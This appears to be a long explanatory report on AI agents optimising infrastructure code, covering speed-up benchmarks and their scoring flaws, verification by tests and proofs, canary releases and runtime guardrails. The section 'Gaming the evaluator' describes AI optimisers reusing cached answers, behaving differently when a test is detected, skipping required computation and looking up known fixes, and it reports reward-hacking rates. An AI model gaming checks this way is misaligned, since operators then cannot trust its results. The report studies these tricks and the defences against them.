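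A speedup doesn't count if the system's output gets worse. Kimi K3, for example, has to stay accurate on 100 questions about long documents. Three of the training tasks replay fixed data and require the loss (the model's training error) to stay within 2% of the original at every update. The speech task's score uses the length of a fixed reference recording, so an agent can't raise it by making the model produce longer speech.

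Wu and colleagues count a result as a success if the speed-up exceeds 1.10:

| Model behind the agent | Successes | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has only ten results because its provider's safety filter stopped the other ten runs. A 1.33× speed-up would let an operator handle the same load with 25% fewer machines, a large saving for a day's work.

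Of the 130 results, 86 (66%) were successes, 35 worked but gained 10% or less, and nine scored zero. Of those nine, four submissions failed to start properly, four did not pass the quality check, and reviewers rejected one for breaking the rules. One of the nine had a measured speed-up of 1.25, which a less careful test would have counted as a success.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the gap between 16 successes and 14 could easily be luck. The 10% threshold also appears to let some noise through, since the team could identify no new optimisation in seven of the 86 successful submissions. The team compares each submission with a baseline speed measured earlier, so a submission can beat the baseline even if the agent improved nothing. Without those seven submissions, the success rate is 61%.

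### One request at a time

These tasks use production-scale hardware but have much less traffic than a commercial service, which would have many users waiting. The text tasks send at most four requests at once, and the Kimi K3 task sends one at a time to all 32 processors.

This probably affects one of the most successful techniques, speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Of the 23 submissions that added or changed it, 22 succeeded. Checking guesses adds little time when the processors have spare capacity, but a busy service has less of it. A company that already used speculative decoding would also gain less than the benchmark suggests, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that their starting systems were optimal.

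Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code that trains an AI model. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This result covers a single task that Anthropic chose. It doesn't conflict with the median of 1.33 for GPT-6 Astra, because the two tests start from different code.

### Changes that work only together

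Running time also depends on how changes to different parts of a program interact. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tests this with 32 scientific programs, such as a simulation of air flowing over a wing. These programs aren't infrastructure, but making them faster takes much the same skills. The agent has eight hours and can run a public test any number of times. A hidden verifier then rebuilds the program and runs it on inputs the agent hasn't seen, often larger ones.

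The score is the share of running time saved. A program made twice as fast scores 50%, while one that is wrong or no faster scores zero. The 16 agents' average scores over the 32 tasks ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 49.2%. Scores for two other agents varied by a few points between repeated runs, so the order of the lower-ranked agents means little.

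Correct results were easier to achieve than large speedups. The verifier accepted 472 of the 512 results, including all 32 from GPT-6.1 Terra, but that model scored only 37.9% because many of its programs were not much faster.

Liu and colleagues also analysed finished programs to find where the gains came from. One version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline speed depending only on its build and runtime settings. Yet in a separate sample of 476 submissions from five agents, only 40 involved tuning the compiler or build. In another program, a code change gave a speed-up of 1.01 by itself and 6.4 once a second change was in place. An optimiser that tested changes one at a time and kept only those that helped would probably have discarded the most effective one.

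### Matching an expert's patch

Two other benchmarks compare agents with human experts. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 cases in which a developer made an open-source project faster. The agent receives the code from before the developer's change and a performance test. It succeeds if its version passes the correctness tests and runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's.

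In May 2025, every agent succeeded on less than 5% of the tasks. GSO reported in its winter update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41%, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*

SWE-fficiency is larger, with 498 tasks from nine Python projects. Each task's score is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. An agent that breaks a correctness test gets the same score as one that changes nothing, which is 0.2 in this example. The highest overall score in the paper is 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348 but listed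 no other model.

A score of 0.225 sounds as if the typical agent-written patch achieves less than a quarter of the expert's speed-up. That is wrong, and the reason is the averaging. SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean of the ratios r₁ to r_N:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

No ratio can count as less than 0.001. Suppose an agent exactly matches the expert on 497 tasks and falls to that floor on the last one. The 497 good results add 497 to the bottom of the fraction and the single bad one adds 1,000, so the agent scores 498/1,497, or 0.33. For the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. The median ratios look very different from the official scores:

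| Model | GSO tasks solved | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.95 |

On a typical task, then, four of these models roughly matched the expert, and newer models would presumably do better.

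The harmonic mean punishes severe failures, which is defensible because an operator may care more about the worst change than the average one. But its penalty for a broken patch depends on how much the expert sped up the code. A broken patch scores 0.5 if the expert's speed-up was 2 and 0.002 if it was 500, even though both patches are equally useless. The score therefore mostly measures whether an agent missed the few very large speed-ups.

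### The machine, the tools and the workload

Whether a patch reaches "expert level" also depends on the computer it runs on. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. Only 39 of GSO's 102 patches and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their benchmark's original standard in every run. For 384 of those 450 tasks, at least one of ten public submissions matched the expert. An operator who could run several agents and keep the best patch would therefore do much better than any single agent's score implies.

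*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 a profiler's summary of where the program spent its time. After each submission, the system rebuilt the program, ran the relevant tests, profiled it again and told the agent to keep going. Compared with a standard agent using the same model, this raised the share of patches that matched the expert from 19.6% to 39.2% on GSO and from 26% to 74% on a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency.

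In one GSO task, the program spent 80% of its time creating small objects in C code, which Python's built-in profiler does not show. With a better profiler, the agent stopped adjusting the Python and wrote a new C routine, achieving a 5.87-fold speed-up. An operator can supply feedback like this without waiting for a better model.

Another weakness is that SWE-fficiency measures speed on a single workload, which the agent has seen. *SWE-Opt* (2026) argues that such a test can't identify solutions that fail under other configurations. An experiment with web caches gives some idea of the problem. For *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues had a language model write 500 rules for deciding what to remove from a full cache, and scored each on the same week-long recording of requests. The best rule equalled or beat 14 established methods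 on that recording, but it beat them all on 48% of the 105 recordings in the collection.

That is still impressive for a rule tuned to one week of one machine's traffic, and the rule was meant to be specialised. But an operator who saw only the first result would expect too much from it.

### Problems with checkable answers

The largest gains over expert-written software come from problems where a program can easily check the answer. Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026), in *Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?*, gave Claude Opus 5 three such problems from scientific computing:

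| Program | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| openTSNE, which draws maps of complex data (one of several configurations) | 140 seconds | 28 seconds | 5 |
| Scoring sets of genes in biological samples | 5 minutes | 2.2 seconds | 136 |
| Counting small patterns in a network of proteins | 35 minutes | 13 seconds | about 160 |

People defined the goal and the checks for each task, then left the agent to work, in one case overnight. On openTSNE, the agent tried about 60 ideas and kept 34, running the project's 174 tests after every change. Most of the openTSNE gains came from details such as better memory use. For the protein network, the agent invented a new algorithm, whose counts had to match those of the best existing program exactly. The original developers of openTSNE and of the older counting program reviewed the results.

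This is good evidence that even mature software written by experts can be made much faster. Poličar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested problems with open-ended goals or with answers that are hard to verify. A cluster scheduler has both difficulties, because operators want several conflicting things from it and no one knows the ideal placement of jobs. The researchers also tested only three problems, which they picked themselves, so the results can't establish how often an agent would fail.

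In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley moved closer to infrastructure by using OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on several published systems problems. One involves language models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, which an engine spreads over several processors. Some experts are busier than others, so the engine must regularly rearrange them, and working out the new arrangement takes time.

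The search found a way to assign experts to processors in an order that reverses each round. For example, if six experts had hypothetical loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, assigning them to two processors in strict turns would give loads of 18 and 15. Reversing the order each round (first, second, second, first, first, second) would give 17 and 16, so the less busy processor would not have to wait as long for the other to finish. The new program balanced the load as well as an unpublished version from a leading AI company and computed the arrangement about five times as fast.

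The other result concerns spot machines, which cloud companies rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to wait for a cheap machine and when to pay full price. On average, the evolved policy cost about 7% less than the best published policy. The team's sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), extended the work to ten problems and three search systems, and its results matched or beat human designs. The experiments relied heavily on simulators and recorded workloads, so the savings in a live service remain uncertain.

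### Gaming the evaluator

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels for NVIDIA chips that were 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that some did not do the required calculation, and that one kernel reported as very fast was slower than the original. The evaluation code had left the correct answer in memory, where a kernel could copy it instead of calculating it. Sakana AI acknowledged the fault and withdrew the claims.

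Nobody has to intend this. A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it will tend to keep any flaw in the test that it stumbles on. Other researchers have since documented similar tricks, and most have a fairly simple remedy:

| Trick | Change to the test | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Save the answer from the first timed run and reuse it in the rest | Use new inputs for every run, or reject code that stores answers between runs | Ma and colleagues |
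| Detect that a test is in progress and behave differently | Keep the scoring code where the candidate can't inspect it | Ma and colleagues |
| Make one case vastly faster and the others slower | Use an average that a single huge gain can't dominate | Shetty and colleagues |
| Leave out part of the required computation | Check the full output, and have someone read the change | Wu and colleagues |

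The third trick exploits the geometric mean, a common way to average speed-ups. If one test runs 1,000 times as fast and another runs at a tenth of its old speed, the geometric mean is 10. The harmonic mean is 0.2, which is much fairer to anyone who depends on the second test. This is a good reason for SWE-fficiency to use the harmonic mean, despite the side effects.

The fourth trick is harder to stop with an automatic check. In *RSIBench-Infra*, one agent sped up speech generation by removing a step that reduces repetition. The speech was still intelligible enough to pass the check, so a reviewer had to reject the change.

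Measured rates of gaming vary widely. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO were tricks that the correctness tests had missed. GSO now compares each patch with the expert's solution and the test cases, and publishes an adjusted score that penalises any tricks it detects.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports even higher rates of reward hacking, at 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, where Meta's KernelEvolve passed all 250 problems, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. It defines reward hacking broadly, as any improvement on the agent's public tests that brings no real improvement on more realistic ones. That would presumably include code that fits the public tests too closely without any attempt to cheat.

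At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues rejected only one of 130 submissions for breaking the rules. They scored finished work using a separate timing job, which leaves fewer ways to cheat, though their reviewers may also have missed some violations. The rate of gaming depends on how easy the test is to game, so no single figure applies to all tests.

Another weakness of benchmarks that reuse old problems is that the answers may be online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), published by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined bug fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of the successful fixes, the model had looked up the answer instead of working it out. That figure covers only bug fixes, but GSO and SWE-fficiency also draw on public code changes. Testers can address the problem by removing the project's later history and restricting internet access during the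 test.

An operator still benefits from a copied fix if it works. Code that games the evaluator is worse, because it may save nothing in production or give wrong answers there. Hidden inputs and separate scoring block the known tricks, but they can't guarantee correct behaviour on every input. That would take a formal proof that the old and new programs are equivalent.

### When failure costs nothing

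In both *RSIBench-Infra* and *Accelerate Bench*, the worst possible score is zero. That makes sense for comparing agents, but a faulty change in production can lose money. Suppose a company releases 100 machine-written changes a year, each saving $20,000 if it works, and seven of them are faulty. (About 7% of the *RSIBench-Infra* results scored zero; the other numbers are invented.) If the faulty changes count as zero, as they do in the benchmarks, the company gains $1.86 million. If one of the seven gets past the company's checks and causes an outage that costs $2 million, the company ends up $140,000 worse off than if it had released none of the changes.

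None of these benchmarks measures maintainability either. Ma and colleagues observed that agents tend to make small edits for particular inputs, which are harder to maintain than the structural changes that experts prefer. Such an edit can score well on a benchmark but slow down engineers who work on the code later. Measuring that effect would mean giving the optimised code to new developers and timing their next change.

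The agents are also given a program to optimise and a repeatable test, an advantage engineers rarely have. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers working in production usually begin with dashboards and traces, and have to work out which part of a large system is worth changing. They may also find that a faster program uses more memory, which a score based only on running time doesn't measure.

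## What tests, proofs and staged release can guarantee

Before releasing a machine-written change, an operator needs evidence about that change rather than the optimiser's average performance. The operator usually tests the change, may then use a proof or a simulation, releases it gradually, and applies limits while it runs. Each of these safeguards stops some faults but misses others.

### Tests on the same inputs

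A regression test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer an engineer wrote down or saved earlier. It catches faults that somebody anticipated or that have happened before. It can miss a fault on any other input, and it usually doesn't measure speed.

Differential testing runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, so a computer can try millions of inputs, including recorded requests and random values. This suits optimisation because the new code should normally do the same job as the old. But it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. It can also miss rare faults: one that affects one input in a billion has only about a 0.1% chance of showing up in a million random tests.

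Rounding makes it harder to decide whether two results match. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and optimisers often change the order of additions. Testers therefore accept any result within a tolerance. A tolerance of 2% would accept both answers here, but it would also accept a faulty program that ignored the two 4s.

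Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, found a more extreme case. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write faster versions of 100 standard kernels, retrying until each passed the benchmark's own tests, which accept answers within a tolerance. Two of the accepted kernels were empty and did no computation. The researchers don't explain how an empty kernel could produce a matching answer, but the right answer may still have been in memory, as in Sakana AI's tests.

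Tests can also miss errors that depend on timing. A graphics processor runs thousands of threads (sequences of instructions) at once. If two threads use the same piece of memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing sets their order, the result can depend on which thread reaches the memory first. Programmers call this a race. The old and new code may produce the same results in every test and then different ones in production, when the timing changes.

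The RESOLVE tool looks for races by running a kernel several times on the same input, delaying some of its memory operations, and checking that every bit of the result stays the same. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tested it by planting faults in 143 kernels, and it detected 92 of them. Of the 51 it missed, 31 could not have changed the result, and the other 20 involved threads that the tool can't separate. Repeating the run without delays would have revealed 90 of the 92, and this check is easy to add to any set of kernel tests. However, two of the four new problems that the team found in much larger kernels appeared only with the delays.

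### An optimisation that fails on overflow

A test checks a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Translation validation is a practical way to get such proofs for optimised code. A checker compares each new program with the original and proves that the new one is an acceptable replacement, finds an input for which it isn't, or stops without an answer. This avoids having to prove that the optimiser always works, which would be hopeless for a language model.

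The optimiser therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker is. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes an early demonstration in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers added unproved optimisations along with checkers they had proved correct, and the compiler as a whole kept its guarantee.

Take an invented scheduler that checks whether a job fits on a machine. The old code tests whether

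used + request ≤ capacity

and an optimiser changes this to

request ≤ capacity − used

The new version can be faster because the scheduler can calculate capacity − used once per machine and reuse the result for every waiting job. The two tests are equivalent for ordinary integers.

But suppose that the program stores each number in 8 bits, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A result outside this range overflows and wraps round, so 256 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 255. The two versions can then disagree:

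| Situation | Capacity | Used | Request | Old code | New code | Does the job fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 100 | 60 | 30 | 90 ≤ 100, accept | 30 ≤ 40, accept | Yes |
| Machine already over capacity | 100 | 110 | 10 | 120 ≤ 100 is false, reject | 10 ≤ 246, accept | No |
| Very large request | 220 | 200 | 100 | 44 ≤ 220, accept | 100 ≤ 20 is false, reject | No |

A machine can be over capacity if, for example, an engineer lowers its limit while jobs are running. The new code then calculates the machine's free space as −10, which wraps round to 246, and sends it more work. Tests in which every machine is within its capacity would never reveal this error.

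The new code corrects the old code's error on the very large request. A checker that requires identical behaviour would report this difference too, because it compares the new code with the old code rather than with what the engineer wanted. If new code is proved equivalent to the old code, it therefore has the same bugs.

A computer could try all 16.8 million combinations of the three values if they were 8-bit numbers, but 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations, so the checker has to treat the values as unknowns and reason about them. It could prove that the new code is equivalent to the old if it assumes that `used` never exceeds `capacity` and that `used + request` never overflows. Someone must then make sure that both assumptions hold in production.

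Real compilers use a slightly looser standard called refinement. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains it for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The new code must give the same result as the old code wherever the old result is well defined, but it has more freedom where the old code's behaviour is undefined. If the addition in the old scheduler code were marked as never overflowing, its answer to the very large request would be undefined and the new code could return anything. The checker would still reject the new code because the two versions give different answers for the machine that is over capacity.

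### How much code can a proof cover?

LLVM's developers already use an automatic checker called Alive2 to vet changes to the compiler. Its main limits are that it checks only one size of number at a time, follows a loop for only a fixed number of repetitions, and can run out of time on long or complicated arithmetic. For example, it failed to prove within two hours that dividing one 32-bit number by another, rounding down and multiplying the result by the divisor never gives more than the original number.

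Liao and colleagues built a tool, Trivet, in which GPT-5.5 writes the difficult parts of each proof and a program called Lean checks the result. A wrong proof wastes time, but Lean should reject it. In a test on 148 code changes, Trivet proved all 74 valid changes correct and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

On easy problems, Trivet takes about eight minutes and Alive2 less than a second, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first. The changes tested were small rewrites of integer arithmetic from LLVM's own records, so the experiment shows that models can write proofs but not that the models' own optimisations are correct. Trivet doesn't yet handle memory operations, floating-point numbers (the usual format for fractions) or most loops.

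Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, tested code that models had written. Their checker, Volta, runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for every output, and then checks whether the old and new formulas are equal. It proved that four model-written kernels were equivalent to simple reference versions:

| Kernel | Lines of assembly code | Time to check |
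|---|---|---|
| Convolution, after 13 rounds of optimisation | 1,312 | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, first version by Claude Code | 562 | 50 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, second version | 587 | 53 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, third version | 771 | 42 seconds |

These kernels are long enough to be realistic, and the convolution ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. The proofs apply only to fixed input sizes and assume that every block of threads behaves like the one Volta checks.

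A more important limit is that Volta treats all numbers as exact. Language models often use a calculation called softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. For two scores x and y, the share of x is

eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

Programmers usually subtract the larger score, m, from both scores first:

eˣ⁻ᵐ / (eˣ⁻ᵐ + eʸ⁻ᵐ)

Multiplying the top and bottom by eᵐ shows that the two formulas are equal. But if x is 100, eˣ is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so only the safe version works. An optimiser could replace the safe version with the plain one and pass a check that assumes exact arithmetic, and the new code could then fail in production on large scores.

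RESOLVE handles more complicated kernels by combining proofs with tests. An agent rewrites the old and new kernels in a simpler form, and the tool accepts each rewrite only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test input. Other agents then write versions of both in a language designed for proofs. These versions must pass the same kind of test, and the agents prove that they calculate the same formula. The proof applies to these versions, which are linked to the real kernels only by tests.

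Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 of their 100 model-written kernels through the whole process and completed proofs for 11. Two of the other three used instructions that the proof language didn't support. The third replaced an exponential with an approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but isn't the same formula. The median time per kernel was 143 minutes, which is reasonable for code that will run on thousands of processors for months but far too slow for checking every candidate in a search.

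Neither sample is large, and each proof covers a single kernel. For software in general, Pavlenko and colleagues describe reliable proof of equivalence as an open challenge. Google required verification of AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit, but nobody has published a comparable proof for a whole machine-optimised database or scheduler. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) points out that a correct rewrite can still slow a program down, so a proof of equivalence doesn't remove the need for a speed test.

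### When the new code should behave differently

A new scheduling rule is meant to place jobs differently, so equivalence to the old rule is the wrong test. Engineers can still prove that the new rule never breaks a fixed limit, such as a machine's capacity, but they need a simulation to estimate how much it will save.

Most such simulations replay a recording of real work. *CausalSim* (2022) points out that this method assumes the change under test would not have altered the recording. If that assumption is false, the estimate is biased, however long the recording is.

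A scheduler easily breaks this assumption. Suppose that a company uses 100 machines and the recording shows that a typical job takes 10 minutes. A new rule packs the jobs more tightly, and the simulator predicts that 90 machines will be enough. But the jobs took 10 minutes because the old rule gave them plenty of room. Packed together, they compete for memory and take 11 minutes, so the company needs 99 machines. The real saving is 1%, not 10%. (All these numbers are invented.)

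Pavlenko and colleagues compare the simulator with production, but this gives limited assurance about the new scheduler. A simulator can reproduce the old scheduler's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the new one, because nobody has yet observed jobs packed so tightly. A short trial of the new rule on a few machines would provide this information.

Some recordings do show what would have happened under a different rule. *Sayer* (2021) describes a Microsoft service that had to decide how long to wait before acting. For two months, the team always waited the maximum of 10 minutes. The record of 13,500 events therefore also showed what would have happened after any shorter wait, whereas a record of two-minute waits could not have shown what would have happened after 10 minutes.

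### Shadow traffic

Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests that an operator sends to the new code without returning its answers to users. This is essentially differential testing with live requests instead of saved ones. It can reveal crashes, wrong answers and slow responses under realistic load without exposing users to them.

Shadow traffic works best for code that only reads data. If a request charges a credit card, the shadow copy must not charge it again, so engineers have to replace the charging step with an imitation, which leaves the real step untested. Like a recording, shadow traffic also can't show how the new code would change what happens next. A shadow scheduler can list where it would have put each job, but the jobs still run where the old scheduler put them.

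The copied requests may contain customers' private data, so the shadow system needs the same protection as the real one. Pavlenko and colleagues write that engineers at Microsoft still build these systems largely by hand because of security and privacy concerns.

### How many machines a canary release needs

In a canary release, the new code handles real work on a small share of machines, and the operator compares them with machines still running the old code. Unlike shadow traffic, this shows what happens when the system uses the new code's answers.

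The comparison needs enough machines to separate a real difference from chance. If n is the number of machines in each of two equal groups, a common approximation is

n = 16 (sd / d)²

Here, d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual machines vary. With this many machines, the test has 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. It also works at the 5% level, so if there is no difference, it will wrongly report one only one time in 20. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.)

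A gain of 0.7%, like the one that Google reports for its scheduling rule, is hard to detect. If machines vary by 20%, the operator needs 16 × (20 / 0.7)², or about 13,000 machines in each group. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Difference to detect | Machines in each group, if sd is 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64 |
| 5% | 256 |
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 0.7% | about 13,000 |

A canary release on 130 machines, with 130 others for comparison, can reliably detect a change of about 7%, which is enough to stop a serious regression but not to confirm a small gain.

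If the group running the old code is many times larger than the canary group, the canary needs only about half as many machines, or 6,500 to detect a gain of 0.7%. Comparing each machine with its own performance the week before can reduce the number even more. If these week-to-week changes vary by only 5%, each group needs about 820 machines. These figures assume that machines vary independently. A thousand machines that depend on the same overloaded database provide much less information than a thousand independent ones.

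A shared database can also hide a fault. Suppose the new code sends 20% more queries to a database that serves the whole fleet. With 1% of machines updated, the database's load rises by 0.2%, and any delay affects updated and non-updated machines equally, so comparing their speeds doesn't reveal the fault. After the full release, the load rises by 20% and the database may fail. To catch this, engineers need to measure each machine's load on other systems as well as its speed.

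### Automatic rollback and false alarms

Many operators have the release system restore the old version, without waiting for an engineer, if errors or delays on the canary machines exceed a threshold. This can limit a fault to a few machines for a few minutes, but only if the fault affects something the system measures and appears during the trial. A slow memory leak that crashes a program after 10 days will pass a two-day canary release.

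Measuring more things catches more faults but causes more false alarms. If a system checks 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will raise an alarm for a harmless change. Operators can require stronger evidence from each measure, but the system will then miss more small regressions.

### Three hundred changes without a failure

An operator may want to relax these checks after a long run of successful changes. If n independent changes have caused no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

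If each change independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. A run of n changes without a failure is therefore evidence, at roughly 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

After 300 changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company that releases 6,000 changes a year could expect up to 60 failures a year. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 changes without a failure. In general, a run of changes without a failure is consistent with about three failures in the next run of the same length.

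Machine-written changes are often not independent, which weakens the evidence further. If a model applies the same edit in 300 places, all 300 may share a flaw that appears only at the end of the year. A new model or a new kind of target makes the old record less relevant, and the rule counts only failures that somebody notices.

### Limits that apply while software runs

A controller that keeps learning needs safeguards after release, because its behaviour next month may differ from the behaviour that engineers tested. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, describe an early framework from Microsoft and Stanford for the small programs that manage each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. SOL separates the part that learns and predicts from the simpler part that acts, so the second part can keep working if the first is slow or broken. Developers must supply several safeguards:

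- A data check discards impossible readings before the model learns from them.
- A model check compares predictions with results and substitutes a safe default if the model is doing badly.
- Every prediction has an expiry time, after which the program takes a cautious action instead.
- A performance check looks for harm to customers, whatever the state of the model, and stops the program if it finds any.
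- A clean-up function stops the program and restores normal settings. An operator can run it at any time, without knowing how the program works.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a program that decides each second whether to run a processor faster than normal. Running faster uses more power and helps only some kinds of work. They deliberately introduced three faults:

| Fault | Result with the safeguard | Result without it |
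|---|---|---|
| Model always chooses the highest speed, when this doesn't help | 18% more power | 268% more power |
| Prediction arrives 30 seconds late | 3% more power | 36% more power |
| 5% of readings are impossible | No loss of performance | 17% lower performance |

The safeguards greatly reduced the damage but didn't always eliminate it. In another test, a program had to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory as the workload changed. It met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. The researchers ran these tests on a single server and chose the faults themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle faults that nobody anticipated.

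*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SOL ties its checks too closely to individual programs. Several learned programs might each pass their own checks while together making the server unfair or slow. The paper proposes guardrails in the operating system that each pair a condition with an action. In its example, a model predicts which storage requests will be slow, so that the system can send them to another disk. Every second, the guardrail checks how often the model has mistakenly sent a request to a slow disk. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail turns the model off and the system returns to its ordinary method. In a test, this reduced the average delay.

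Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails could work against each other. One might respond to slow requests by moving work to another disk, and a second might respond to that disk's extra load by moving the work back. Operators would need to test guardrails together, and a minimum wait between actions should help.

Other guardrails block an unsafe action before it happens. *HELIOS* (2026) describes a system in which language models evolve a policy for placing services on rented cloud machines. A separate layer checks every placement the policy proposes. It keeps premium services off spot machines, which the cloud provider can take back, and allows at most 5% of services to move in one step. If the policy crashes, the layer acts as if it had proposed nothing. *HELIOS* includes a proof sketch that these limits hold for any policy, even one designed to cause harm.

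Such a guarantee is valuable because it holds however the policy changes, but it covers only the listed limits. A bad policy could still move services to needlessly expensive machines, and at 5% per step it could move all of them in 20 steps.

Fixed limits may reduce efficiency somewhat, as Gamble and Gao accepted for Google's cooling plants, but they can also improve results. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) tested a simulated controller that sets prices and capacity for a cloud of graphics processors. The controller scored 339 with a guardrail and 31 without one, presumably because the guardrail kept it out of states in which unfinished work piled up. The simulation was simplified, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real cloud.

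### What rollback can't undo

Rollback restores code or settings, but it doesn't undo everything the code has changed. It works well for the index that Microsoft's database service built and then removed, because removing an index leaves the underlying data in place. But if an optimised compaction rule has a bug that drops one record in a million when it merges files, and the database has already deleted the original files, restoring the old rule stops further losses without bringing back the missing records. To recover them, the operator needs a backup from before the bug, and may lose newer data by using it.

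A change of storage format can make rollback dangerous. If the new version writes files that the old version can't read, the old version may crash or misread them after a rollback. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the change into stages. They first release a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. They start writing the new format only when that version is running everywhere, and they delete the old files later. At each stage, the previous version can read everything on disk.

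Rolling back a change doesn't undo all of its effects outside the software. An operator can't recall an e-mail, a leaked password or a wrong answer that a customer has already acted on. In a physical plant, restoring the old settings doesn't immediately restore the old temperature, and it doesn't repair a pump that the new settings have damaged.

Keeping a full history makes more changes reversible. Pavlenko and colleagues log every update to their agents' shared knowledge base. To undo an update, they replay the log up to an earlier point and rebuild everything that depends on it. The same approach can protect customers' data if the operator can afford to store the history and privacy rules allow it. Otherwise, the safest policy is to keep deletion and format changes outside the optimiser's permissions, so that a person has to approve each one.

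## Reviewers, explanations and trust

Human approval protects a service only if the reviewer can recognise a bad change. The evidence on whether people can do this comes from surveys, review records and experiments. Most of it concerns ordinary code, so it applies only loosely to schedulers and databases that a machine has optimised.

### What engineers would delegate

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. It asked where they most wanted AI to help and what they did not want it to handle. In the part on infrastructure and operations, 101 people gave substantive written answers. The researchers identified four kinds of work that these people would delegate:

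| Work to delegate | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence about alerts and incidents | 40.6% |
| Writing and debugging the configuration that builds and deploys software | 33.7% |
| Sorting and ranking maintenance work | 16.8% |
| Sorting customers' support requests and drafting replies | 11.9% |

Some answers covered more than one kind of work, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

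Respondents most often asked for help at the start of an incident, when an engineer has to work out which services have failed, what changed recently and whether something similar has happened before. They wanted software to collect that evidence into a short brief so that they could spend their time on the diagnosis.

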